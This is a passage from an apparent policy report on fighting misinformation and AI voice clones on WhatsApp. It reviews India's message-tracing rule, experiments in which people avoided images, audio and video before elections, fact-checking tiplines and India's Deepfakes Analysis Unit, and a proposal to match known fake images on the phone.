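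Friction looks more promising, because the forwarding limits are a form of friction and seem to have reduced forwarding. It also works on people who have never noticed a label, which matters for older users. It would do most for people who are about to forward something. It would do less for someone who listens to the heart specialist and stops taking her tablets, because she has no reason to forward the message.

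WhatsApp's other tools for judging a message are poorly suited to synthetic audio. The app offers a shortcut for searching the web for the text of a highly forwarded message, according to WABetaInfo, but a voice note has no text to search for. Users who choose the shortcut also disclose the message to a search company. WhatsApp's help page tells people to look out for spelling and grammatical mistakes, which a language model rarely makes. The page also correctly warns that people can edit photos, audio and video to mislead, but it doesn't explain how to tell when they have.

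The survey measured what people believed about the labels, not what they did. Someone might hesitate on seeing the double arrow without being able to explain it, or understand it and forward the message anyway. The results therefore cast doubt on whether the labels work, but don't show that they have no effect.

### Counting forwards and tracing the first sender

Recipients can tell from the "forwarded many times" label that a message has passed through a long chain of forwards, but they learn nothing about the people who forwarded it. WhatsApp does not learn which users forwarded a particular message either. The forward count is therefore one of the least intrusive measures available, but the Indian government considers it inadequate for the same reason.

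In February 2021, the government issued new rules for internet companies. Rule 4(2) requires large messaging services to be able to identify the "first originator" of a message if a court orders it, or if a government authority orders it under section 69 of the country's information technology law (Money9). According to Tech Observer (2021), the government says it needs tracing only to prevent and investigate "very serious offences" against the sovereignty and security of the state, and Ravi Shankar Prasad, the minister responsible at the time, said tracing would not affect how WhatsApp normally works.

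The demand responds to a real problem. The lynchings that led WhatsApp to limit forwarding began with rumours, and a forward counter cannot help the police find who wrote them. The police can question recipients one by one about who sent them the message, but that is slow and fails as soon as one person has deleted the chat.

WhatsApp objects that it cannot trace one message without preparing to trace them all. It cannot know in advance which messages a court will ask about, so it would have to keep some record connecting every message to its first sender. IAPP's *WhatsApp sues Indian government over IT rules* quotes a company statement comparing this to keeping "a fingerprint of every single message sent". Even if officials asked only about serious crimes, the record would also cover a woman telling her family group about an illness.

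The rule limits who may ask for the information, but the objection is to how much information has to exist, so both sides can be right. A narrow list of offences protects people from unjustified requests, but not from a leak, an employee misusing the records, or a later government lengthening the list.

Tracing would also be a weak tool in the kind of case this dispute seems to be about. The first person to send the heart specialist's voice on WhatsApp may well be the nephew, who found it on a video site. An order to identify the first originator would lead the police to him and not to the forger. The rule refers to the first originator in India, as Oneindia's *Delhi HC asks Centre to respond to pleas by FB, WhatsApp* notes, so it also puts at risk an ordinary user who passes on something made abroad. Each AI variant would have its own first sender, and a fingerprint of one recording would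 not match the next. Tracing might work better against a careless person who types a rumour into a group from his own phone. It therefore fails in much the same circumstances as the forward counter, and it also requires records about everyone's messages.

In May 2021, WhatsApp asked the Delhi High Court to declare Rule 4(2) unconstitutional and beyond what the underlying law allows, and to protect the company from criminal liability for not complying. That August, the court asked the government to respond, according to JURIST's *India high court issues notice to government in WhatsApp challenge* (2021). In March 2024, India's Supreme Court sent related challenges from other courts to the Delhi High Court, LawStreet reported.

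At a hearing the following month, WhatsApp's lawyer, Tejas Karia, told the judges that "if we are told to break encryption, then WhatsApp goes". The court asked whether any other country had such a rule, and the company said there was none, "not even in Brazil", according to Udayavani's *Delhi HC adjourns hearing on Facebook, WhatsApp pleas challenging IT rules* (2024). The judges said that privacy is not an absolute right and the court would have to strike a balance. They set the next hearing for August 2024.

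In *Can India Force WhatsApp To Break End-To-End Encryption?*, Naregal (2026) reported in August 2026 that the case was still pending two years after that date. Naregal looks for an answer in *Podchasov v. Russia*, a 2024 judgment in which the European Court of Human Rights found that a Russian duty to decrypt messages violated the right to private life. Indian judges may find that reasoning persuasive, but the judgment does not bind them.

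## Avoiding images, audio and video: experiments before elections in Brazil, India and South Africa

WhatsApp's forwarding limits slow down people who pass messages on. Recipients can also act, by opening less of what they receive. They can turn off automatic downloads of images, audio and video, which people normally do to save mobile data. A recording or photo then stays closed until the user taps it.

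Two experiments have used this setting to test what happens when people see and hear less of the images, audio and video in which most false messages spread. They are also the most direct tests so far of whether receiving false messages on WhatsApp changes people's beliefs.

### Three weeks without media in Brazil

Ventura, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) ran the trial reported in *Misinformation Beyond Traditional Feeds* before Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Earlier experiments had paid people to leave Facebook for a few weeks, but WhatsApp is harder to give up. In a seminar on the team's later work, Ventura (2025) explained that people rely on it at work and in their personal lives, and that a sample of people willing to quit would poorly represent everyone else. So the team let participants keep the app and asked them to avoid images, audio and video on it.

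The researchers recruited Brazilian adults through Facebook advertisements. From 15 September until three days after the vote, a randomly chosen group turned off automatic downloads and agreed not to open any image, video or recording. The comparison group did the same for only three days. Because both groups had agreed to give up media, they were less likely to differ in their willingness to do so. Participants sent weekly screenshots of WhatsApp's storage information so the team could check whether they had followed the rules. Of the 773 people who enrolled, 732 finished.

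In *Deactivation Experiments* (Ventura and Tucker, 2025), participants saw eight headlines after the election. Four were true stories from mainstream news and four were false rumours that fact-checkers had debunked during the experiment. One rumour was that the electoral authorities would annul the ballot of anyone who voted for president but left the other races blank. Participants reported whether they had come across each headline before and whether they thought it was true.

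People who avoided media recalled 0.38 standard deviations fewer false rumours. If the scores followed a bell curve, about 65% of the comparison group would have recalled more rumours than the typical person who avoided media. Recall of true news also fell, but by considerably less, which makes the result more convincing. After three weeks of avoiding media, people might have been inclined to answer "no, I haven't seen that" to everything, but that would have lowered both numbers by similar amounts.

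Yet the two groups were equally likely to believe the rumours. They also did not differ in wellbeing or political polarization, which the researchers measured by asking about policies and about feelings towards supporters of the two main candidates.

The average effect on belief combined two opposite results. Avoiding media made people better at identifying false rumours if they had been receiving political content on WhatsApp several times a day, but significantly worse if they had rarely received any. The team had not planned this comparison, and it splits an already small trial into smaller groups, so it needs replicating. If it holds up, avoiding media could make a 70-year-old who uses WhatsApp mainly to see pictures of her grandchildren worse at spotting false rumours, because she may get little political content.

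### Three elections in 2024

*Reducing Social Media Usage During Elections* (Majumdar, Ventura and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment around India's general election and South Africa's national election in spring 2024 and Brazil's local elections that autumn. Of the 2,426 people enrolled, 2,220 finished (653 in India, 742 in South Africa and 825 in Brazil).

This time there were two treatments, each lasting four weeks. Some participants avoided media as before. Others did not have to avoid media but had a daily limit on WhatsApp use, which was ten minutes according to the preprint's abstract and five according to the team's 2025 presentations. Each treatment had its own comparison group, which followed the same rule for three days. In *Misinformation Exposure Beyond Traditional Feeds*, Ventura (2024) reported that everyone could earn $15 for completing surveys and sending weekly screenshots,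 and that people in the four-week groups earned another $45 if they kept to the rules.

| Outcome | Brazil, 2022 (732 people, three weeks) | Brazil, India and South Africa, 2024 (2,220 people, four weeks) |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of false rumours | Fell by 0.38 standard deviations | Fell |
| Recall of true news | Fell by considerably less | Fell |
| Exposure to uncivil political discussion | Not among the outcomes | Fell |
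| Ability to judge whether headlines were true | No change | No change |
| Political polarization | No change | No change |
| Wellbeing | No change | Rose |

The abstract of *Reducing Social Media Usage During Elections* gives the direction of these effects but not their size, so it is unclear whether avoiding images, audio and video worked better than a time limit. The difference would matter because a time limit cuts conversation along with rumours, while people who only avoid media can still write to their families as much as they like.

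According to the abstract, the drop in misinformation came "at the expense of keeping up with political news". Both treatments remove true reports along with false ones, and the researchers did not try to separate them.

The two trials differ most clearly on wellbeing. In 2024, people who cut down reported feeling happier and less anxious, particularly those who replaced WhatsApp with offline activities. The first trial found no such effect, which could be because it was shorter, had a smaller sample or had no time limit. The benefit may be smaller for people who live alone and cannot easily get out, since using WhatsApp less may leave them with less company.

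Early results from India and South Africa showed no political effects except a change in identity-based prejudice in India. Ventura called those results very preliminary, and the later abstract covering all three countries reports no shift in political attitudes.

### Fewer rumours, same beliefs

The trials are too small to show that false messages on WhatsApp do no harm. *The effects of WhatsApp on exposure to misinformation and political attitudes* (2023), a presentation of the first trial, reports that the trial was unable to detect small to moderate effects on belief and polarization.

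A rough calculation shows how large an effect on belief the experiments could have missed. Suppose the number of rumours recalled and the number believed each had a standard deviation of about one rumour out of four. Participants who avoided media then heard about 0.4 fewer rumours each. Suppose also that hearing a rumour makes a person 20 percentage points more likely to believe it, which would be a large effect. Participants who avoided media would then believe 0.08 fewer rumours each, a difference of 0.08 standard deviations. A trial of 732 people in two equal groups can reliably detect only differences of about 0.2 standard deviations or more. Pooling everyone in the 2024 trial would lower that threshold to about 0.12, which is still too high to detect this difference reliably.

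By the same calculation, if hearing a rumour raised belief by much more than 50 points, the effect would probably have shown up in the first trial. The results are therefore evidence against the idea that WhatsApp users believe whatever they receive, but they are compatible with rumours persuading one listener in five. Across millions of people before a close election, that would be a serious problem.

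Avoiding media might also leave beliefs unchanged if people judge rumours mostly by their politics. Participants who had avoided media met some of the rumours for the first time in the final survey and had to judge them on the spot. A voter who already distrusts the electoral authorities may accept the story about annulled ballots immediately, whether she hears it from a cousin or reads it in a questionnaire, so keeping it off her phone for three weeks would change little. Ventura and colleagues (2023), in *WhatsApp increases users’ exposure to false rumors*, mention this kind of motivated reasoning among their caveats. It also fits Ramos and Van Boven's finding that partisan bias in judging headlines grows with age.

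However, Lyons found that having seen a claim before raised belief in it most among Americans aged 60 and over. If the same is true of voice notes, older people should benefit more than younger ones from hearing a rumour twice instead of five times. Neither trial has published a result that would show whether they do.

Experiments on other platforms have had similar results. Ventura and Tucker list studies in which people left Facebook or Instagram, saw posts in chronological order, stopped seeing reshared posts or took a two-week "news vacation". Each changed what people saw without changing their political attitudes. Together they suggest that large, fast effects are unlikely. Short experiments provide little evidence about slow effects, though, because a month without rumours may not undo opinions formed over ten years of reading them.

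Carney (2023), in *The Effect of Social Media on Voters*, tested the opposite change and did find an effect. During an election in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, he randomly invited people to join WhatsApp groups run by political parties. Joining increased their political knowledge, helped them tell true news from false, and shifted their preferences towards the party running the group. The gain in knowledge is consistent with the 2024 trial, where people who used WhatsApp less kept up with the news less. The shift in preferences suggests that WhatsApp can change political attitudes within one campaign, at least when people start receiving a steady stream of messages from one side. Removing some of the messages people already receive is a weaker test of whether WhatsApp can change attitudes.

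Ventura and colleagues warn against concluding that WhatsApp plays no role in politics. Their trial measured the direct effect on people who received less media, and it does not rule out that malicious groups use the app to organise and mobilise supporters. It also cannot show what would happen if a whole family avoided media, which would leave fewer people to forward a recording.

All of this concerns politics. Neither trial tested medical advice, where people may be easier to persuade, or requests for money.

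### Whether older people would give up voice notes

The published accounts of the two trials give no ages, except that participants were adults, and no results for older people. There were probably few older participants, because Facebook advertisements miss the many older Brazilians who send messages but do not use social networks. The researchers also screened for people who used WhatsApp for more than five minutes a day and only on a phone. A much larger trial may not fill the gap either. In its *Deactivation Experiment*, CSMaP, the New York University centre behind the Brazilian study, plans to test reduced social media use around the world and compare countries by income, inequality and democracy.

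In the first trial, about a third of the 1,135 people invited did not enrol, even though they had passed a screening that asked whether they were willing to join. Most of those who enrolled stayed to the end, but they were paid, and ordinary users would not be paid to do without photos and recordings.

Many older people who avoided images, audio and video would lose the greetings and voice notes that keep them in touch with family. Recordings also matter to anyone who finds typing slow or reading hard. In a later talk with the same title as his first, Ventura pointed out that images, audio and video dominate misinformation where literacy is low because they are easier to understand. That also makes them useful to older people with little schooling, who would lose the most by avoiding them.

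A milder version would be to turn off automatic downloads but still open whatever looks worthwhile. This adds a tap, and the fall in forwarding after WhatsApp introduced its limits suggests that small obstacles change habits. But the trials combined the setting with a promise not to open anything, weekly checks and payments. Nobody seems to have measured the effect of the setting alone, which could be very small once tapping becomes automatic.

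Opening only what relatives send would not help much, since the aunt received the fake heart specialist from her nephew. A better rule might be to open what relatives have recorded or photographed themselves and skip anything marked "forwarded". She would still see the grandchildren's birthday pictures and most of the conversation. The rule would fail when someone saves a clip and sends it as a new message, as the nephew did, or when a fraudster messages her directly using a clone of a grandson's voice.

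Avoiding images, audio and video protects people from synthetic media however realistic it becomes, because a recording that nobody plays cannot persuade anyone. However, the trials did not measure AI-made material separately, and the rumours they asked about were ordinary political ones. People who avoid media also still receive text, and AI-written arguments can persuade readers. If many people stopped opening video, campaigners would have good reason to write instead.

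Turning off automatic downloads poses almost no risk to privacy. It sends no messages to the company, the police or a fact-checker, and it exposes nobody else in the group. The researchers in these trials asked for screenshots of storage and usage rather than chats. The remaining worry is that a relative may change the setting without asking. A son can do this on his mother's phone in under a minute, and she may notice only that her friends' pictures have stopped opening.

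## Tiplines: India's fact-checking numbers and its Deepfakes Analysis Unit

Someone who doubts a voice note they have played can ask a fact-checker about it. On WhatsApp, this usually means forwarding the message to a tipline, an account that receives doubtful messages and replies with a fact-check. In late 2021, WhatsApp listed 54 fact-checking organisations with accounts on the app.

### What happens to a forwarded message

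If the aunt receives the heart specialist's advice as text and forwards it to a tipline, a chatbot first replies with a menu. Meedan, a non-profit that makes the tipline software Check, uses the bot to explain the service and reduce the number of messages that fact-checkers cannot use. The software then compares her message with claims the fact-checkers have already dealt with. If it finds a match, it immediately sends her the existing fact-check.

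If it finds none, her message joins a queue. A fact-checker decides whether it contains a claim that evidence could settle and, if so, consults doctors or official sources and writes a report. The software sends the report to the aunt and to everyone else who has submitted something similar.

Matching has to work even when two people word the same rumour differently. A language model therefore turns each message into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers, and gives similar lists to messages with similar meanings. In this invented example, each list has only three numbers.

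| Message | Embedding |
|---|---|
| A top heart doctor says stop your blood-pressure tablets | 0.9, 0.4, 0.1 |
| Famous cardiologist: throw BP pills away | 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 |
| The polling station at the school has closed | 0.3, 0.2, 0.9 |

The software multiplies the numbers in two lists pair by pair and adds up the results. For the first two messages, this gives 0.72 + 0.20 + 0.02 = 0.94. It then divides this sum by the product of the two lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The product here is 0.955, so the similarity is 0.98, although the two messages have no words in common. The first and third messages score only 0.46.

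A tipline has to set the similarity score above which two messages count as the same claim. If it is too low, people receive fact-checks about something else, and if it is too high, fact-checkers get old claims back as new work. One such model, tested on Indian languages, did best with a threshold of 0.9. It scored 0.73 on a measure that combines the share of its matches that are right with the share of true matches it finds, where 1 is perfect. On English and Hindi it scored 0.85. A message telling people to keep taking their tablets is about the same subject as the rumour, so it might also get a high similarity score.

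This kind of matching is useful against AI-written variants. Their embeddings should stay close together even when each names a different hospital, so a tipline can answer them all with one fact-check.

Voice notes are harder, because the software must either transcribe them or compare the sound itself. In a study of Brazilian tiplines described below, the researchers matched videos by their pictures alone, so a clip of a real doctor with a cloned voice laid over it could match the genuine clip.

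### What an Indian tipline caught in 2019

Kazemi, Garimella and colleagues (2022), in *Tiplines to uncover misinformation on encrypted platforms*, tested whether a tipline receives the messages that spread most widely. PROTO, an Indian media organisation, ran the tipline during the 2019 general election with technical help from WhatsApp. Between March and June it received 157,995 messages. The 82,676 distinct messages were about 38,000 texts, 35,000 images and 10,000 links. The researchers compared them with messages sent in the same months to more than 5,000 public groups that discussed politics.

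Of the images that appeared more than 100 times in the public groups, 67% had also reached the tipline, compared with 23% of such texts. Published fact-checks matched only 12 of 119 popular texts. Kazemi and colleagues suspect that fact-checkers mostly looked for claims on open platforms such as Facebook and Twitter and so missed what was circulating on WhatsApp.

About half of the images found in both the tipline and the public groups reached the tipline first. Among the tenth shared most in the groups, about 80% did. The images that reached the tipline first had probably been circulating in private chats. Only a quarter of the sets of similar images sent to the tipline appeared in the public groups, which also suggests that users were forwarding material from chats that researchers could not join. Some of it may have come from public groups that nobody was monitoring.

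In a second, less favourable calculation, the researchers counted how often people posted each item in the public groups before and after it first reached the tipline. Only 39% of image posts and 32% of text posts came afterwards. This is hard to reconcile with the 80%, because almost all posts of an image that reached the tipline first should come after the tip, and the most popular images make up much of the total. The paper does not explain the difference. The 39% is the more cautious estimate of what a tipline could achieve, but it still assumes that a fact-check appears as soon as the first tip arrives and that everyone sees it.

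A journalist reviewed 559 sets of similar texts that users had submitted and found that 257 (46%) contained a claim a fact-checker could investigate. The others included advertising and messages from users asking what had happened to their earlier tips. The most common election rumour told voters missing from the electoral roll to demand a "challenge vote". It arrived 2,121 times in 213 different wordings and five languages, so a good matching system could have answered most of those tips with one fact-check. Another false message, submitted about 1,000 times, claimed that three blue ticks on WhatsApp meant the government had seen a message.

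These results come from a heavily advertised service during a national election, and a tipline may catch much less in a quiet month. The data also contained no voice notes or video files.

### Three fact-checkers in Brazil

*Analyzing Misinformation Claims During the 2022 Brazilian General Election* (Hale, Belisario and colleagues, 2024) did include video and audio. It used data from three Brazilian fact-checkers, which received 49,422 submissions from 14,959 users between 1 September and 15 November 2022. A third of the submissions were videos, and images and links made up almost a quarter each. Only 1,379, or 2.8%, were audio.

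That is about 18 recordings a day for the three organisations together, in a country where voice notes are very popular. Brazilians may have received few suspicious recordings in 2022, when cloning was harder, or they may not have thought of recordings as something they could check. The data are consistent with either explanation.

More than half of the users sent only one item, while 5% sent 41% of the distinct items. One person sent 299. Among people who sent at least two messages, 93% used only one of the three tiplines.

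The researchers also found that the number of distinct text claims rose almost in a straight line with the number of users. If the tiplines had been close to seeing every rumour, this growth would have slowed as later users repeated what earlier ones had sent. The finding is compatible with the Indian result, since a tipline can catch most of the very popular images and still miss thousands of obscure claims. AI makes obscure claims easy to produce, so the messages that tiplines miss may become a larger part of the problem.

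Brazil's electoral court ran a separate chatbot, which WhatsApp promoted heavily and which also passed questions to fact-checkers. It received 223,621 queries over the same period. Texts sent to the chatbot averaged 35 characters and looked like web searches, while those sent to the fact-checkers' own tiplines averaged 637 characters and were often long forwarded messages. The chatbot's most common query was "ballot security", which it had given as an example. It accepted only text for its first three weeks, which explains part of the difference.

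Older people may find it easier to type a short question than to forward a recording to an unfamiliar number. But a fact-checker who receives only "heart doctor tablets true?" cannot tell whether the voice in the recording is synthetic.

### How long the answer takes

Shahi and Hale (2025), in *WhatsApp Tiplines and Multilingual Claims in the 2021 Indian Assembly Elections*, measured how quickly six Indian fact-checkers replied to 580 text claims in English, Hindi and Telugu. 451 people sent the claims between March and May 2021, during state elections and the country's second wave of Covid-19. The fact-checkers took an average of 2.92 days to publish a check after a claim first arrived, and they finished about 94% within four days. They were fastest in English, at a little over two days, and slowest in Telugu, at just over three.

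The average leaves out tips that nobody checked, so the typical wait for any answer was probably longer. About two thirds of the 580 claims (384) received a label such as "inconclusive", "out of scope" or "please send more" instead of a verdict. Many of the users who sent these claims seem to have misunderstood the service. One asked for the capital of India, and another wrote, in Hindi, "Somebody please talk to me, the matter is serious".

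Three days is slow compared with how fast rumours spread. In the 2019 data, half of all tips about a given claim arrived within an average of five hours, and 90% within 128 hours, or a little over five days. If the pattern was similar in 2021, well over half of the people who asked about a new claim did so before its fact-check appeared. Melo and colleagues found that images in public groups tend to disappear within two days, so the fact-check comes too late for most of a claim's first circulation. It is more useful when a claim returns, as debunked claims on WhatsApp often do, because the tipline can then answer immediately.

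A tipline is little use against a fraudster who clones a grandson's voice. He wants the money within the hour, and his message is new each time, so the tipline has no earlier claim to match it with.

### The Deepfakes Analysis Unit

India's Deepfakes Analysis Unit checks whether AI made or altered a recording, whereas ordinary tiplines check what a message claims. The Misinformation Combat Alliance, a group that includes Indian fact-checkers, opened the unit in March 2024, less than a month before voting began in the general election. Meta supported the project, and Tattle, an Indian organisation that builds tools against harmful content, set up the tipline in two months. According to Meta's *MCA’s WhatsApp Helpline* (2024), users could forward audio and video to it and get help in English, Hindi, Tamil or Telugu. Tattle's *Annual Report* mentions languages added since then.

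Pamposh Raina, who runs the unit, describes its procedure in *Year of elections*, an article for the World Economic Forum. A bot first guides the user through submitting a file, which staff then review themselves. If they suspect AI, they run the file through several detection tools, some from partner companies and some free. When at least three tools indicate manipulation, they send the file to outside forensic experts. The unit then writes a report, publishes it on its website and sends it to the user.

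To illustrate the effect of a three-tool rule with invented numbers, suppose the unit uses five tools that make mistakes independently of one another.

| Performance of each tool | Chance that at least three of five flag the file |
|---|---|
| Wrongly flags 10% of genuine recordings | Under 1% |
| Catches 70% of fakes | 84% |
| Catches 40% of fakes, for example because of background music | 32% |

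The rule protects genuine recordings very well and helps with fakes that most tools can catch, but it does worse than a single tool on difficult fakes. Real detectors probably make many of the same mistakes, because developers train them on similar material, so both the benefit and the harm should be smaller than in the table. Raina does not explain what happens to a suspicious file that only two tools flag. Tattle's *What is the DAU* (2026), a draft description of the unit's data, lists contradictory results from detection tools as one of the project's difficulties.

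The staff's judgment therefore matters as much as the software. In 2024, a poor-quality video supposedly showing President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. snorting white powder spread in the Philippines. The Filipino fact-checkers at VERA Files consulted the unit, which interpreted the tools' results and approached one of its forensic partners, GetReal Labs. VERA Files' *Polvoron video crumbles* first attributed the conclusions to the tools, and its editors later corrected it to credit the people who had interpreted the results.

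When Raina's article appeared, soon after the 2024 election, the unit had received hundreds of distinct audio and video files, mostly video. Fully faked videos were less common than real footage with a synthetic soundtrack. Many clips combined an AI voice with simple editing. The fakes mostly imitated politicians, business leaders, actors and news presenters, and the business leaders often appeared in videos promoting financial scams. Raina also reported that synthetic speech was harder to identify than synthetic pictures, particularly when someone had mixed in noise or music. Voice notes, which older people may find hardest to judge, are therefore also the messages that give the unit the most trouble. The unit has since added a detector made for audio, according to Thomé, who works for its maker, Aurigin.ai.

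The unit reported cases to ElevenLabs, the voice-cloning company, which then banned a series of users. Reporting works only when the forger used a company's service rather than a program on their own computer.

The Deepfakes Analysis Unit checks whether recordings are synthetic, not whether the advice in them is true, although its replies include its partners' fact-checks. If a real doctor recorded bad advice about blood-pressure tablets, the unit would correctly find the voice genuine, and a worried listener might take that as approval of the advice.

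The unit does not appear to have published its reply times. Its GitHub project page describes a speedy response as important, but checking a new clip is unlikely to take only minutes when the procedure ends with outside experts. Later senders of the same clip should get an answer faster, because Tattle's software groups similar files.

### Fewer fact-checkers, more AI

Both the ordinary tiplines and the unit depend on fact-checking organisations, many of which rely on money from Meta. In January 2025, Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and use notes written by users instead. The programme continued in India at that point, with 11 organisations working in 15 languages, according to Business Standard's *Meta's fact check in US shift sparks misinformation fears in India*.

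A year later, Meta cut its fees to Indian fact-checkers by between a third and a half for six months. The Wire's *Meta to Slash Fees of Fact Checking Partners in India*, which cites reporting by The Hindu, warned of layoffs at smaller organisations. A former deputy editor at The Quint, a news site and one of the unit's partners, wrote in the Columbia Journalism Review that grants from Meta had paid for the site's six or seven fact-checkers, who published around 90 stories a month. *Global fact-checkers soldier on despite funding cuts* (Francisco, 2026) describes a Mongolian fact-checking centre whose main source of income was also Meta.

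Meanwhile, AI is taking up more of the fact-checkers' time. BOOM, another of the unit's partners, published 1,067 fact-checks in 2025, of which 219 (20.5%) concerned AI-generated content, up from 8.35%, according to *BOOM Annual Report 2025* (Chowdhury, 2026). These figures reflect what BOOM's staff chose to check, not how common AI-made messages are on WhatsApp. A team that loses a third of its budget while the share of its work involving AI more than doubles will probably take longer to reply.

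The unit was still operating in early 2026. Its parent organisation, now called the Trusted Information Alliance, listed it as one of its initiatives, and Tattle was preparing the unit's data for public release. In late 2025, the unit's website still named Meta as a supporter. The fee cuts affect the partner organisations, and it is unclear whether Meta also reduced its support for the unit. Cuts at the partners would hurt the unit anyway, because Raina relies on them for translation and news of regional rumours.

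This arrangement gives Meta a lot of influence over whether users of its messaging app can get a message checked. A tipline can work without the company reading any chats, but somebody has to pay the people who answer.

### Who sends tips

The number of people who use these services is tiny compared with the number who use WhatsApp.

| Service | Period | Submissions | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROTO's tipline, India | March–June 2019 | 157,995 | Not reported |
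| Three fact-checkers, Brazil | September–November 2022 | 49,422 | 14,959 |
| Electoral court's chatbot, Brazil | September–November 2022 | 223,621 | Unknown |
| Deepfakes Analysis Unit, India | March 2024–February 2025 | Hundreds of distinct files by mid-2024 | Over 10,000 |

India has more than 400 million WhatsApp users, so the unit's 10,000 users equal about one in 40,000, and some of them were fact-checkers or lived abroad. In Brazil, about 138 million people used instant messaging in 2021, so roughly one in 9,000 wrote to the three tiplines.

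None of these services has published its users' ages. Kazemi and colleagues, Hale and colleagues, and Shahi and Hale all worked with anonymous identifiers, which protect users but make it impossible to tell whether a tip came from a student or a retired teacher. A tipline could include an optional question about age band in its opening menu. This would reveal very little about users and would be the simplest way to find out whether older people use tiplines at all.

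Few older people are likely to use a tipline. They have to know the number and be comfortable using an unfamiliar service, which would put off many of the older Indians in the HelpAge survey. Above all, they have to suspect that something is wrong, which is unlikely when a relative sent the message. Tiplines therefore mainly serve people who are already suspicious, though one such person in a family group can share the answer with the others.

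In *Fact Checking Chatbot*, Lim and Perrault (2024) showed 527 Singapore residents 16 news headlines in pictures of a WhatsApp-style conversation with a fact-checking bot. The bot labelled each headline true or false and attributed the label to the government, news outlets or AI, or named no source. The researchers made half the labels wrong to see who followed the bot and who judged for themselves. Overall, the results supported using a chatbot, but the different fact-checkers had mixed effects. People who reported high trust in the government judged the headlines less accurately and tended to follow the bot less when the government had endorsed it.

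Only 48 of the participants (9%) were 65 or older, compared with 19% of Singapore's population. Any percentage based on 48 people has a margin of error of about 14 points, which is too wide to show whether a chatbot works differently for them. Participants also had to be fluent in English, which many older Singaporeans are not. They did not have to find the bot, doubt a message or forward anything, because the researchers had done this for them.

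Taiwan has a design that avoids some of these steps. On LINE, the main messaging app there, volunteers run Cofacts, a chatbot that works much like a tipline. Members can add another bot, Auntie Meiyu, to a group chat, where it compares posts with known false claims and replies when it finds a match. An older member does not need to doubt a message or know how to submit a tip, and no relative has to contradict her. But the bot can recognise only claims that someone has already checked, so it would miss a new voice clone, and some people may not like being corrected by a machine in front of their family.

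### What a tip gives away

Tipline operators receive only the messages that users choose to send them. This makes tiplines much less intrusive than a system that scans everyone's messages, although researchers have proposed using tiplines' collections of known fakes to check messages on users' phones.

The operator does, however, learn the message's content and the sender's phone number. The researchers in Brazil received random identifiers in place of phone numbers, so someone on the fact-checkers' side had the real ones. Asking whether a rumour about an HIV drug is true may reveal something about the sender's own health, and asking about a political rumour may hint at how she votes.

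Someone who sends a tip also shares other people's words, as does someone who reports a message to WhatsApp. A screenshot may also show several relatives' names and pictures. Kazemi and colleagues warn that malicious users could deliberately send a tipline other people's personal information.

The Deepfakes Analysis Unit shares files with more people than an ordinary tipline does. Its staff may send a recording to several detection services and then to a forensic laboratory, and may describe it in a public report. This is a privacy concern when the recording is real, as when a grandmother sends in a voice message to check that it came from her grandson, but not when it is a fake of a famous heart specialist. Tattle interviewed potential users of the unit's data and studied how to release it ethically. This was a reasonable precaution, because someone who forwards a clip to get an answer may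 not expect it to end up in a research collection.

Auntie Meiyu is convenient, but it exposes more of a group's messages than a tipline does. To find false claims, the bot has to receive everything that members post, including the messages nobody doubts. A daughter who adds it to protect her mother from rumours also decides for everyone else in the chat that the bot will receive their messages.

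## Matching known fakes on the phone: a research proposal and Europe's scanning law

Auntie Meiyu, the Taiwanese bot that corrects false claims in group chats, has to receive everything a group writes. A phone could check messages itself, because it already holds a readable copy of each one. If WhatsApp put a list of known fakes on every phone, the app could look for matches and warn the owner without sending the message anywhere. Reis, Melo and colleagues (2020) proposed such a design for pictures in *Can WhatsApp Benefit from Debunked Fact-Checked Stories to Reduce Misinformation?*

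The most advanced plans for checking messages on phones target images of child sexual abuse, and the European and British laws discussed below concern that material, not misinformation. They matter here because software that recognises one kind of picture will recognise another if someone changes the list of images it looks for.

### How two copies of a picture match

Two copies of one photograph seldom contain the same data, because WhatsApp compresses pictures and people crop them or take screenshots. Reis and colleagues therefore compared pictures by perceptual hash, which depends on how a picture looks, instead of comparing the files. They used PDQ, which Facebook uses to find similar images. PDQ shrinks the picture to a small grey square and describes the square as a mixture of patterns, from broad patches of light and dark down to finer detail. It keeps 256 of the broader patterns and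 writes 1 for each that is stronger than the median and 0 for each that is weaker. Compression mostly damages fine detail, so nearly all of the 256 bits stay the same.

The software compares two hashes by finding how many positions differ, and counts them as a match if that number is at or below a threshold. The hashes below are invented and have only 16 bits.

| Picture | Hash | Bits that differ from the listed fake |
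|---|---|---|
| Fake on the list | 1011 0010 1110 0100 | 0 |
| The same fake, recompressed | 1011 0110 1110 0100 | 1 |
| A family photo | 0010 1011 0110 1101 | 7 |

With a threshold of 2, the phone matches the recompressed fake but not the family photo. With a threshold of 0 it would miss the fake, and with a threshold of 7 it would show a warning for the family photo.

Two random 16-bit strings differ in at most 2 bits about once in 480 comparisons, which is why real hashes are longer. PDQ hashes have 256 bits, and a common threshold counts two as a match if they differ in at most 31. Two random strings would practically never be that similar. Real pictures are not random, though, and a doctored news photograph can have nearly the same hash as the original, so the method can mistake one for the other.

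### What the phone would do

Suppose the heart specialist's false advice circulates as a picture, with an invented quotation next to his portrait. In the proposed design, WhatsApp collects hashes of pictures that fact-checkers have found false, including those Facebook has already dealt with on its public platform. It stores these hashes on every phone with the app and updates them from time to time.

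When the nephew tries to send the picture, his phone hashes it and checks the hash against the list. If there is a match, the phone can warn him or refuse to send it. If he sends it, his phone encrypts it as usual. The aunt's phone decrypts the picture, hashes it and repeats the check, which helps if her list is newer than his. If there is a match, her phone can show a warning with details of the fact-check and stop her forwarding the picture.

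A PDQ hash needs 32 bytes, so a list of 100,000 fakes would take up about 3 megabytes, roughly the size of one photo. Reis and colleagues suggest compressing the list with a Bloom filter, a compact way to test whether an item is on a list. But a standard Bloom filter finds only exact matches, so it would miss the recompressed fake in the table, whose hash differs by one bit. A plain list therefore seems better.

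The design's appeal for older users is that they would be warned about a fake picture without having to suspect it. People who would never write to a tipline would still see the warning, and it could state outright that fact-checkers have found the picture false, which the "forwarded many times" label does not. But Reis and colleagues did not test a warning on people of any age, and they acknowledge that the evidence on whether such labels backfire is inconclusive. They left WhatsApp to decide whether to warn users, stop them from forwarding the picture or block their accounts. WhatsApp opposes client-side scanning and has shown no public sign of adopting the design.

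### How many shares a list could have flagged

To estimate the benefit, the team collected images from public political groups around Brazil's 2018 election and India's 2019 election. They gathered images that fact-checkers had labelled false, used PDQ to find copies in the groups, and checked the matches by hand. Then they counted how often members had posted each image before and after its first fact-check.

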